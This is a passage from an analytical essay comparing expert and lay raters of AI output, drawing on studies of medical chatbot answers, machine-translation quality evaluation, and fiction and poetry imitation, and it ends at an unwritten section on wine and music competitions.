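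When the two criteria conflict, the ranking records the opposite of whichever answer the clinician chose after weighing them. Suppose A is more accurate and B is less harmful. The rule changes a vote for A to B because B scored higher on harmlessness, and a vote for B to A because A scored higher on accuracy. Such cases must be rare, since contradictions of any sort are rare, but a safer rule would leave these votes unchanged or always put harmlessness first.

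An adjusted vote still produces a winner when both answers would harm the patient. An expert threshold would reject both, so using the scores to veto answers protects patients better than using them to adjust the ranking.

### Cases where the groups agree

Experts and lay people sometimes prefer the same answers. In an influential 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to questions from a public online forum. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies. They judged 45.1% of them empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026). In that review, AI also scored higher than physicians on empathy in five of six direct comparisons.

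In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), 224 users and three physiotherapists rated two replies to a question from a health forum, one written by another physiotherapist and one by ChatGPT-4. About 86% of the users rated ChatGPT's reply higher for empathy, and 87% rated it higher for comprehensibility. The physiotherapists considered it more accurate and much more comprehensive. But the study used only one question, and everyone read the human reply first. ChatGPT's reply was also much longer, at about 290 words to the physiotherapist's 55, and included instructions for exercises. More than a third of the users had a degree in a health-related field. A longer and more detailed answer can please everyone when the detail is right, so this case can't show how users would have rated the reply if one of the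 exercises had been dangerous.

Experts preferred human replies to the chatbot's when the questions were harder. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 queries about drug treatment that a German university hospital's drug information centre had received, almost all from physicians. Three evaluators, whom the paper calls "beginner", "advanced" and "expert", compared the centre's replies with those of ChatGPT 3.5. They preferred the centre's in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, respectively.

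The three raters agreed, but none was a lay rater. Even the beginner was a physician with a year's experience in internal medicine and toxicology. They also recognised ChatGPT's replies in at least 69 of the 70 cases, so their preference may partly reflect a dislike of AI. All three were authors of the paper.

The clinicians' preferences show at least that clinicians don't always favour the longer reply. The centre's replies had a median of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. Any physician should also notice ChatGPT's worst mistakes. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. Many lay readers would have no reason to doubt either statement. But a patient who injects Actrapid every day would spot the first error at once, so a target user can sometimes catch an error that a lay rater without the illness would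 miss.

The evaluators agreed much less about where the errors were, with agreement beyond chance of only 0.49. The beginner found factual mistakes in 32 of ChatGPT's replies, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Krichevsky and colleagues say that these counts rose with expertise, but the advanced evaluator's count was lower than the beginner's. The three could still agree on nearly every winner because ChatGPT's replies were so much worse that they didn't need to find every mistake. If two answers were similar in quality, a single missed error could change which one an evaluator chose.

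Krichevsky and colleagues point out that Ayers's team did not have its evaluators check the replies for factual accuracy. The results may therefore differ because of what the experts had to look for as well as how hard the questions were.

### What to ask an expert

Lay raters seem to catch errors that conflict with common experience or with something else in the answer. They are much less likely to catch a false statement about an unfamiliar drug or operation. Omissions are even harder for them to catch because there is no statement to doubt. Their approval is therefore weakest as evidence on the questions people most need help with.

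Showing the same pairs to clinicians fixes part of this. The MOOVE votes suggest that clinicians who notice a difference in accuracy usually vote for the better answer. But they can't vote on an error they haven't noticed, and a quick preference vote gives them little reason to look for one. A developer with only the MOOVE votes would also not know that nearly a fifth of the harmlessness ratings for GPT-OSS, the clinicians' favourite, were failures.

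For every answer, developers can also ask each expert whether anything in it could harm the patient and whether it leaves out a warning the patient needs. This takes longer than a vote alone, but much less time than writing a rubric for every case.

One expert per answer won't be enough. Krichevsky's advanced evaluator was a physician with four years' experience who was explicitly looking for mistakes. If all 39 replies that the expert flagged did contain errors, this physician caught at most 59% of them. Two such physicians working independently would both miss about one faulty answer in six, and more if they tend to overlook the same errors.

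## Does the gap come from who judges or how they judge? Evidence from translation

Many of the lay people in the medical studies answered vaguer questions than the experts did, so part of the gap may come from how they judged. Translation is a good field for measuring that part because researchers have changed the raters in some experiments and the procedure in others. A claim Microsoft made in 2018 prompted many of these experiments.

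### The parity dispute

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The researchers used a test set and rating procedure from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw isolated sentences in random order and scored each translation from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no significant difference between the average scores of the human and machine translations. Careless raters make that standard easier to meet, because random scores hide real differences. But the crowd workers weren't scoring at random, since they rated the system's translations significantly higher than those by non-professionals.

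Microsoft published its data, and two teams re-examined it. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared the judgments of two professional translators with those of three language-technology researchers, who were bilingual but had no translation qualifications. Both groups ranked a professional's translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. They worked through each article in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. Scores were calculated from wins and losses, much as Bradley–Terry scores are. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's, with scores of 2.25 and 1.20. The researchers' scores were 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant.

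The professionals seem to have noticed faults in the better machine translation, Microsoft's, that the researchers missed or forgave. The professionals also agreed with each other more often (kappa 0.25 against 0.13), and consistent raters produce wider gaps than erratic ones even if their preferences are the same. But consistency alone should widen every gap by roughly the same factor. The professionals' gap between Microsoft and Google was about 1.5 times the researchers', while their gap between the human translation and Microsoft's was 2.7 times as wide.

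With so few raters, one unusual person could produce this result. The groups also differed in native language. One professional was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, who may be more tolerant of English that follows the Chinese closely.

Toral and colleagues also found a flaw in the test set, unrelated to the raters. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences came from English articles that WMT had translated into Chinese, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On these sentences, Microsoft's system scored slightly but not significantly above the human translator.

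In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) used only professional translators as raters and varied how much text they saw. Some compared the translations with the Chinese source text for accuracy, and others saw only the English and judged how good it was.

| Share preferring the human translation (ties excluded) | Isolated sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
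| Accuracy | 46% | 58% |
| Quality of the English | 62% | 69% |

Like Microsoft's crowd workers, the professionals showed no significant preference for the human translation's accuracy when they rated isolated sentences, so replacing the crowd did not by itself overturn the claim of equal accuracy. They preferred the human translation for accuracy only when they could read the whole article. In one six-sentence article, for example, the machine called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences has little reason to object to the name.

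The two teams later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which advised WMT-style campaigns to hire professional translators, show them whole documents and use only original source texts. WMT had already made the last two changes in 2019, but not the first. That year, a human translation from English to Czech was rated significantly better than a machine translation system that had beaten the human one the year before. Changing the procedure was apparently enough to reverse the result.

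### Marking errors instead of giving scores

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google (2021) went further and had professional translators justify their scores. The translators highlighted each error and recorded its type and severity, following a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The study used translations from WMT's 2020 competition, with ten sets each for English to German and Chinese to English, some by people and the rest by machines.

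In this version of MQM, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, which is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. A segment too garbled to mark gets 25 points, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25.

The German sentence "Die Bank schließt ihre Leipziger Filiale im Juni" means that a bank is closing its Leipzig branch in June. The translation "The bench is closing her Leipzig branch in June" has a major error ("Bank" can mean "bench", but not here) and a minor one ("her" should be "its"), so it scores 5 + 1 = 6. The translation "The bank is closing its Leipzig branch in July" has one major error, the wrong month, and scores 5. An English speaker who doesn't check the German would object only to the first translation.

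MQM changed the rankings a great deal. In WMT's official results, the three human translations into German ranked first, fourth and tenth out of ten. Based on the professionals' error marks, they ranked first, second and third. From Chinese to English, one human translation ranked last of the nine that WMT rated, but second of ten under MQM, behind only another human translation.

The official ratings differed from MQM in too many ways to show which difference mattered. A mix of researchers and translators gave the official German ratings, while crowd workers gave the Chinese–English ones. The crowd workers never saw the Chinese and compared each translation with an English reference, a human translation used as the model answer. To isolate the effect of the raters, Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same 0–6 scale, with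 the whole document visible.

| English to German | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Crowd workers and professionals nearly agreed about the best human translation, but the crowd workers scored the best machine translation more than a point higher. This disagreement was systematic, so more ratings would not have removed it. The scoring method mattered much less. Professionals who used the 0–6 scale and other professionals who used MQM ranked the ten German translations in the same order, except that sixth and seventh place were swapped.

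This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters even when the procedure stays the same. But the study did not require crowd workers to spend as long on each translation as the professionals did, so the gap could reflect rushing as well as lack of training.

The crowd workers may have misjudged the paraphrased translation, which linguists had made by rewriting an existing human translation with different words and sentence structures wherever they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

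Removing careless workers doesn't seem to fix this. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), only about a fifth of the crowd workers passed tests that included repeated and deliberately damaged translations. Those who passed still ranked a human translation last, whether they read the translations or heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. However, they compared each translation with another English version instead of the German original, which penalises a good translator who chose different words, however careful the rater is.

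### Time, selection and credentials

If crowd workers mainly need more time, developers can fix the problem without hiring experts. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence on this from English-to-Russian translations. The team recruited 13 professional translators, who had to pass an editing test and an interview. They used a new scheme called RATE, which has fewer error categories than MQM but five severity levels, and scores accuracy and fluency separately.

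A second panel consisted of in-house raters who were native Russian speakers with tested, advanced English. The team did not require them to have a translation degree or translation experience. They used Error Span Annotation (ESA), the simpler scheme that WMT had used, in which raters mark errors as major or minor and then give an overall score. Popov, Negodin and colleagues compared both panels with WMT's annotators.

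| Per translated segment | WMT annotators | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked (average) | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors marked (average) | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |

The professionals marked about seven times as many errors as WMT's annotators. But the in-house raters, who used the same scheme as WMT's annotators and needed no credentials, closed two-thirds of that gap (2.69 of 4.01 errors) and 96% of the gap in major errors (1.46 of 1.52). The additional errors that the professionals marked beyond the in-house raters' count were nearly all minor or debatable.

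In-house raters also told the translations apart almost as well as the professionals did. Their overall scores divided the eight sets of translations into six significantly different groups, compared with seven for the professionals and two for WMT's annotators.

Although the counts were similar, the in-house raters found only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked. The overlap between two in-house raters was not much higher, at 59%. The severity labels aren't fully comparable, because the in-house raters labeled errors as major directly, while the professionals' figure combines the top two of RATE's five levels.

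Popov, Negodin and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter even more than the annotation scheme. The large difference between WMT's annotators and the in-house raters supports this, because both used ESA. But the team had also tested the in-house raters' English and trained them with examples of major and minor errors, and these raters spent more than four times as long on each segment as WMT's annotators did. The experiment can't show which of these differences helped most.

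It is even harder to say what the professionals' credentials added. Compared with the in-house raters, they had more training, had passed a harder selection process, used a different scheme and took longer. No rater used both schemes. Popov, Negodin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford an experiment to separate the effect of the scheme from that of the raters.

Spending more time may also be a result of noticing more errors rather than the cause, because raters have to highlight and label each error they spot. WMT's annotators spent about 52 seconds per marked error and the in-house raters about 44, so the in-house raters' extra time is roughly in line with their extra marks. This would be true whether more time helped them see more errors or marking more errors took them longer. Telling annotators to take two and a half minutes might therefore achieve little if they don't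 know what to look for.

### The same scheme for experts and lay raters

A follow-up study, *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026), removes one of these complications. It gave professional translators and in-house raters the same RATE scheme and training materials. The raters marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, and the team measured how closely each panel's marks matched a professional translator's.

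| Compared with a professional's marks | Errors found | Severe errors found | Same translation ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another professional | 46.8% | 65.3% | 75.3% |
| In-house raters, two translations side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| In-house raters, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 42.7% |

WMT's annotators found a smaller share of translation errors than a professional did, by 34.5 percentage points. In-house raters who saw two translations of the same text side by side closed 27.0 points of that gap, or 78%. Showing them the second translation accounted for 7.5 of those points, and a developer could make that change without hiring anyone. Replacing the in-house raters with professionals raised the share of errors found by another 7.5 points.

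The in-house raters caught up without marking everything that looked doubtful. In the side-by-side layout, about 47% of their marks matched an error that a professional had marked, compared with 44% of another professional's marks. WMT's annotators did better on this measure, at 62%, but they marked few errors and missed many that professionals marked.

Even the last 7.5 points may not come entirely from expertise. The professionals took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the in-house raters took 5, and nobody tested the two groups with equal time. The in-house raters were also unusual lay raters, because they evaluated text for a technology company and had passed an English test that many crowd workers would have failed.

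The comparison also favors professionals, because other professionals set the standard. An in-house rater who notices a real problem that professionals tend to overlook gets no credit for it. That standard is inconsistent too, since one professional found less than half of what another had marked.

In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) of Apple found a similar limit when they compared repeated MQM annotations of the same translations. On a scale where 1 means that two annotators marked overlapping passages every time, agreement was only 0.51. When the annotators also had to give the same severity, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. In the first RATE study, professionals found more errors than the in-house raters, and almost all of the difference was in minor errors. The professionals therefore added most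 on the kind of error that annotators agree about least.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues also tested language models as raters. Three models combined found 60.3% of the errors that a professional had marked, more than another professional found, and their marks were about as likely to be right as the other professional's. They were worse at choosing the better translation, matching the professional's MQM ranking 69% of the time, compared with 75% for another professional.

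### Fifteen keen readers

All the raters in the RATE studies could read both languages, but the target users of a translated novel are mostly people who can't read the original. If careful reading were enough to bring these readers close to the experts' verdict, developers could rely on them for at least some questions about quality.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), a study known as LAIT, recruited 15 people who read between 12 and 120 books a year. It used the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese, each about 8,000 words in English. The readers compared the published English translation with one that AI agents had drafted, reviewed and revised. They first read each version straight through and said which they would rather continue. After a day's break, they compared the versions side by side in passages of about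 300 words, highlighted good and poor wording, and chose again.

The readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 judgments of whole excerpts, which could be chance. They also preferred it in 522 of 772 close comparisons, a majority that remained significant after Ferstler and colleagues allowed for repeated judgments by the same readers.

But close reading may not have changed what people preferred, since the two results, 63% and 68%, are nearly the same. If readers really favoured the human translation 68% of the time, a study with 30 judgments would get a statistically significant result only about half the time. The close comparisons gave a clearer result mainly because there were many more of them.

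Readers seemed to agree more when they read closely. Each novel had two readers, and they preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books, no better than chance. On the short passages they agreed 64% of the time, compared with about 56% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 80% on passages where both thought one version was significantly better.

Ferstler and colleagues didn't have professional translators judge the same novels, so their study can't directly show whether keen readers agree with experts. The readers' preference does resemble that of the professionals in the parity dispute who saw only the English. Leaving out ties, those professionals chose the human version in 62% of comparisons between sentences and 69% of comparisons between articles. But they were judging news stories, and the machine translations were eight years older than those of the novels.

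The readers also highlighted about 101 words in every thousand as poor in the AI translations, compared with 43 in the human ones. Their most common criticism of the AI versions was awkward sentence structure. But they didn't always prefer the human translation. Both readers of one novel preferred the AI version, choosing it for 88% of the passages. In another comparison, readers liked the AI's "bento containers" better than the human translator's "plastic containers".

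Even after reading both versions in full, the readers identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 cases. In 28 of 30 cases, they assumed that the version they preferred was the human one. One reader mistook a human translation for AI because it used long dashes. Their preference for human translations therefore didn't depend on reliably detecting the AI. They could still judge the prose well, because a person can recognise a clumsy sentence without knowing who wrote it.

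These readers could not judge accuracy. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues had commissioned a second professional translation of the Chinese news articles, and an editor had revised it heavily to make the English smoother. One bilingual member of the team then checked 150 sentences for errors. The revised human translation left out some of the meaning in 62 of them, compared with 34 for the machine translation and 22 for the original human translation. Someone who read only the smoother English could not have noticed these omissions, just as a parent can't notice that advice about a baby's fever is missing a warning. Better instructions and more time don't help raters find omissions if they can't see or read the source.

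### When the human translation is no longer the best

Errors by human translators matter more as machines improve. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, November 2026) examined WMT's MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024. WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference as well as in the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none of the three, placing between second out of 15 and ninth out of 19. Depending on the language pair and year, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error.

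This result comes from the same detailed error marking in which human translators ranked first in 2020, so lay raters' failure to spot errors can't explain it. It also doesn't prove the crowd workers of 2018 right, because they were judging a much older system.

One cheap way to use lay raters is to have them compare a machine translation with a human reference in their own language, but errors in the reference make this method less reliable. If the reference gives the wrong date and the machine translation gives the right one, a careful rater will mark down the machine translation. The more closely raters follow the instructions, the more consistently they will make this mistake.

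Kim and colleagues' result seems to conflict with LAIT, in which readers preferred human translations to those of newer AI models. However, the human translations were of very different kinds. LAIT used published novels by literary translators, while WMT's references were made for a test, and some are poor. The 2023 Chinese–English reference, for example, ranked twelfth out of 16 and had errors in 87% of its segments. The criteria also differed. Freitag and colleagues found that accuracy errors account for most of the difference in MQM scores, whereas LAIT's readers could judge only the English.

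The professional translators in the first RATE study scored accuracy and fluency separately, each out of 100. They rated the best machine translation, by a system called Dubformer, above the human translation for accuracy (83.7 to 80.8) but below it for fluency (84.1 to 87.1). With equal weights, the two are practically tied at about 83.9 each. The human translation scores higher overall only if accuracy has less than about 51% of the weight.

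A publisher of novels might reasonably choose a weight below 51%, and a company translating safety instructions should choose one well above it.

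## Is lay preference a different taste or a less practised one? Evidence from fiction and poetry

Someone who reads both languages can prove that a translation gets the original wrong, but a new story has no original to check it against. When trained and untrained readers disagree about a story, the untrained readers may value different qualities, or they may value the same qualities but have less practice at noticing them. The second case is the only one in which a model trained on experts' choices would give general readers what they would come to prefer themselves.

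### Two groups of readers, the same passages

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, such as Ernest Hemingway or Han Kang. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from 2024, received the same instructions.

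The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. In a second round, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison. The readers made 10,920 judgments in all, half about which passage was better written and half about which was closer in style to a real passage by the author.

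The results are in the form of odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a passage that readers choose 75% of the time has odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's, and anything above 1 favours AI. But every win for one passage is a loss for the other. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), the human passage's odds are (1 − p) / p, and

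odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

When trained readers judged quality, they chose the human passage over the prompted AI one 73% of the time, or 2.7 times as often. The paper describes this as an eightfold preference for human writing, based on an odds ratio of 0.13, but that ratio squares the odds and so makes the preference look stronger than it was.

| Writing quality | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
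|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The averages for prompted AI hide large differences between models. Trained readers chose Claude's passages 43% of the time, with a margin of error that includes 50%, but chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. General readers liked GPT-4o best and chose it 62% of the time. The two groups were therefore 43 percentage points apart on GPT-4o but only 16 apart on Claude. The gap could change with newer models.

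Chakrabarty and colleagues first published the study in October 2025, with 159 readers in total, and called the general readers' results mixed. They had planned for 120 general readers and ended up with 516. These readers' preference for prompted AI is now clear (the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.53 to 2.15). Adding readers after seeing the results can make a chance difference statistically significant, but that is unlikely to explain a preference this clear.

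The passages are also very short, and a reader can't judge plot or pacing from 450 words. The paper cites a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text, close to the general readers' 57%. Yet the keen readers in the LAIT study, who had much longer extracts, mostly preferred human translations to those of newer AI models.

### How a divided group can lean one way

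General readers barely agreed with each other about the quality of prompted AI writing (their kappa was 0.08, against 0.41 among trained readers), yet as a group they leaned towards it. Perhaps most of them chose for personal reasons, such as enjoying dialogue or disliking gloomy endings, but nearly all gave a little credit to prose that is easy to follow. Averaging their choices would then cancel out the personal reasons and leave the shared preference for easy prose.

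Averaging also makes a group's verdict more repeatable. If kappa is treated as the reliability of one reader's choice, the reliability of an average over n readers is roughly

nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

This gives 0.68 for three trained readers. About 24 general readers would be just as consistent, but as a group they would often choose the other passage.

Trained readers must share a standard for the prose itself, because they agreed more after fine-tuning made the AI's passages harder to detect. On the prompted passages, they could have agreed just by spotting the AI and voting against it. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of those passages, and trained readers chose a passage less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it. But Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, and the readers' kappa for quality rose to 0.67 even though their choices between AI and human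 passages split 58 to 42. They agreed about which of the AI's passages were better than the human ones and which were worse.

General readers seem to respond to some of the same things as trained readers, but more weakly. When fine-tuned GPT-4o replaced the prompted version, the AI's share of votes rose from 19% to 58% among trained readers and from 62% to 70% among general readers. Fine-tuning had removed many clichés, so the AI should have lost votes among general readers if they simply liked what trained readers disliked. This is some of the best evidence that lay preference is a less practised taste, because people recognise a phrase as a cliché only after meeting it many times.

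However, the fine-tuned round used only 30 of the 50 authors, and fine-tuning changed much more than the clichés. Some of the improvement may come from the original authors' own writing. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, similar training led models to echo books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Chakrabarty and colleagues regenerated any passage that copied the original word for word, which makes outright copying unlikely but doesn't rule out a borrowed image or rhythm.

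### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the explanations that the 28 trained readers and the first 131 general readers wrote for their choices. General readers mostly praised prose that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow, and they seldom explained how a passage moved them. Trained readers wrote more (126 words on average, compared with 79), quoted more often, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon adds that trained readers disliked stock metaphors and over-explained emotions.

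Some of these explanations seem to reflect a difference in taste. In one pair, a trained reader praised a passage for its idiosyncratic voice, which was full of internet slang. A general reader had to reread the same passage, found its conversational style hard to follow and chose the plainer one. Both noticed the voice but disagreed about whether it was worth the effort. That effort also depends on practice, because a reader who has met many similar narrators doesn't need to reread.

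Other explanations suggest that the reader missed the point. One general reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Had the reader known this, they would have recognised the length as deliberate, but they might still have disliked it.

Readers can respond to an effect without being able to name it, so vague reasons don't prove weak perception. A trained reader and a general reader compared two imitations of the novelist Marilynne Robinson, and both chose the one by the fine-tuned AI. The trained reader pointed to a series of clauses built on the same pattern, while the general reader called the passage very poetic.

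The trained readers' standards were less secure than their explanations suggest. A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the readers gave interviews about their choices. Before the interview, each received ten pairs in which a judge had preferred AI writing to the reader's own work, and five in which the reader had preferred AI writing to a colleague's. One was "pretty horrified". Another began to doubt their grasp of language, and a third asked what in their writing was "mine alone". Several no longer trusted themselves to recognise AI prose.

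AI had won all 15 pairs used in the interviews, which made it look more dominant than it had been and may explain some of the shock. It matters more for choosing raters that one writer worried about having looked mainly for readability and therefore picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. If so, even a trained reader can fall back on the general reader's criterion when comparing short passages one after another.

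### Poems that lay readers preferred

An older experiment found a similar lay preference in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used poems by ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet, such as Chaucer, Dickinson or Eliot, and five AI imitations of that poet. They were more likely to think a human had written the AI poems than the poet's own.

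Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who were told nothing about the author rated the AI's poems higher, Nature Asia reports. People gave a poem lower ratings when told it was by AI, whether or not it was, so a preference for AI poems seems to depend on not knowing their source.

Porter and Machery suggest that the AI's poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. This explanation combines a preference with an error. Nobody is wrong to enjoy a simple poem more than a difficult one, but a reader who takes a meaningful line for nonsense has missed something, like the drinkers in Hume's story who couldn't taste the leather. Practice could correct that error but might not change the preference, since a reader can work out what Eliot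 meant and still like the simpler poem better.

Davis (2024) states his opinion of ChatGPT's poems in his title, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. He is a computer scientist, not a poet or a critic, so people don't need a literary credential to think poorly of these poems. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish whether the people who liked them would change their minds with more reading.

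### Poets and students

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, compared expert and lay ratings of human-written poems. Students had about ten minutes to write a three-line science-fiction poem. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the 205 poems for creativity. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

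Noise can't explain such a low correlation. The average rating from ten students had a reliability of only 0.58, but the average over all the students reached 0.94, and the poets' average 0.83. Noise at these levels would multiply a correlation by about √(0.94 × 0.83) = 0.88, so without it the correlation would still have been only about 0.25. The students had a shared taste, although it took many of them to show it, and it was only weakly related to the poets' taste.

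The students' scores averaged 4.47 and the poets' 3.09, but this is doubtful evidence that the students were much more generous, because one poem averaged 6.88 among the students on a scale that was supposed to stop at 6. If the students' scores were simply on a longer scale, the correlation would not change.

*Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.71 between expert and novice ratings of short stories by students. Most people read or watch stories all their lives, but few read much poetry. If practice closes the gap, lay and expert judgments should be closest where lay people have had the most practice, as they are here. But two kinds of writing are limited evidence, and length may also matter, since a whole story gives a reader much more to judge than a three-line poem does.

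The 0.71 is probably consistent with the fiction study, in which trained and general readers leaned in opposite directions, because the two involved different kinds of writing. Stories by ordinary students probably differ a great deal in basic competence, which almost anyone can see. Passages by MFA writers and AI models are nearly all competent, so readers have to choose between them on qualities about which tastes differ.

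### Does exposure change what people prefer?

People with some training or a strong interest tend to fall between novices and experts. Kaufman and Baer call them "quasi-experts" and give an MFA candidate in art as an example, so they might also include some of the trained readers in the fiction study. In one study they describe, experts and novices differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings, with quasi-experts in the middle, but all three groups tended to agree about figurative paintings. In another, ratings by gifted high school students with a keen interest in writing correlated with experts' ratings.

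We would expect these results if practice changed taste, but they would also appear if it didn't, because teenagers who already enjoy difficult prose are more likely to read a lot of it and then apply for a creative writing degree. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to provide the exposure themselves.

Dollinger and Shafran tried a brief version of this in 2005, in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*. Five psychologists looked at 16 drawings that showed the range of work in an earlier study, then rated 200 students' drawings for creativity. Their ratings followed the same overall pattern as those of five artists. In an older study of children's collages, which Kaufman and colleagues describe, psychologists' ratings correlated at only 0.44 with artists'. The difference suggests that even a short look at examples may help, but the two studies used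 different tasks and few judges.

Rating creativity also differs from liking something. A psychologist who has seen 16 drawings knows which ideas are common and which are rare, and can score the rare ones higher without enjoying them more. Kaufman and colleagues thought basic training might bring novices' ratings of poems closer to poets' too. Even if it did, a developer would still need to ask the trained readers which poems they wanted to read again.

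The fiction study includes a rough test of exposure. When judging style, readers saw a real passage by the author beside the two imitations. General readers chose the prompted AI 51% of the time in this task, compared with 57% when they judged quality without the real passage. Seeing a good example may have made them more demanding, as Hume would have expected. But they were also answering a different question, since a passage can be well written without resembling the author's style.

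### Better, or only learned?

Followers of Hume and of Bourdieu would both predict that a year of reading would lead general readers to choose as MFA graduates do, so an experiment showing this would not decide between them. Hume's followers would conclude that the readers had learned to notice more, and Bourdieu's that they had learned which choices educated people approve of.

Kaufman and Baer avoid the problem by defining what is creative in a field as whatever its experts collectively consider creative, an opinion that only other experts can overrule. On that definition no experiment could show that poets judge poems badly, so the 0.22 can't be evidence that they judge them well. The 2008 paper is more cautious and accepts that the public may be the better judge when a studio wants to know how many people will pay to see a film.

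Comparing different kinds of training could help answer this question. Suppose romance novelists, MFA teachers and critics in another country each taught a group of general readers. If each group came to prefer its own teachers' favourites, that would suggest training passes on a local taste. If the groups came to favour the same passages, the quality of the passages would be a better explanation. The fiction study doesn't provide this comparison, because its trained readers were judging work by people from the same small set of American programmes. One of those writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that AI's "homogenizing voice" was no different from the effect of an MFA.

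A more direct test would be to have general readers read a dozen prompted AI passages and a dozen human ones each week for several months, without instruction, and keep choosing between new pairs. If they tired of the AI's stock phrases and began to prefer the human passages, the trained readers' verdict would have predicted the general readers' own later preferences. Even people who care nothing for literary opinion would then have a reason to give that verdict weight. If the general readers' choices didn't change, the case for overruling them would be much weaker.

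The result would matter most for writing that people see often. Someone who reads a single AI story may never tire of its metaphors, and a first impression is a fair guide to whether they will enjoy it. But someone who reads a chatbot's prose every day gets far more practice with its habits than a paid rater who compares ten short passages.

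## How consistent are experts? Evidence from wine and music competitions

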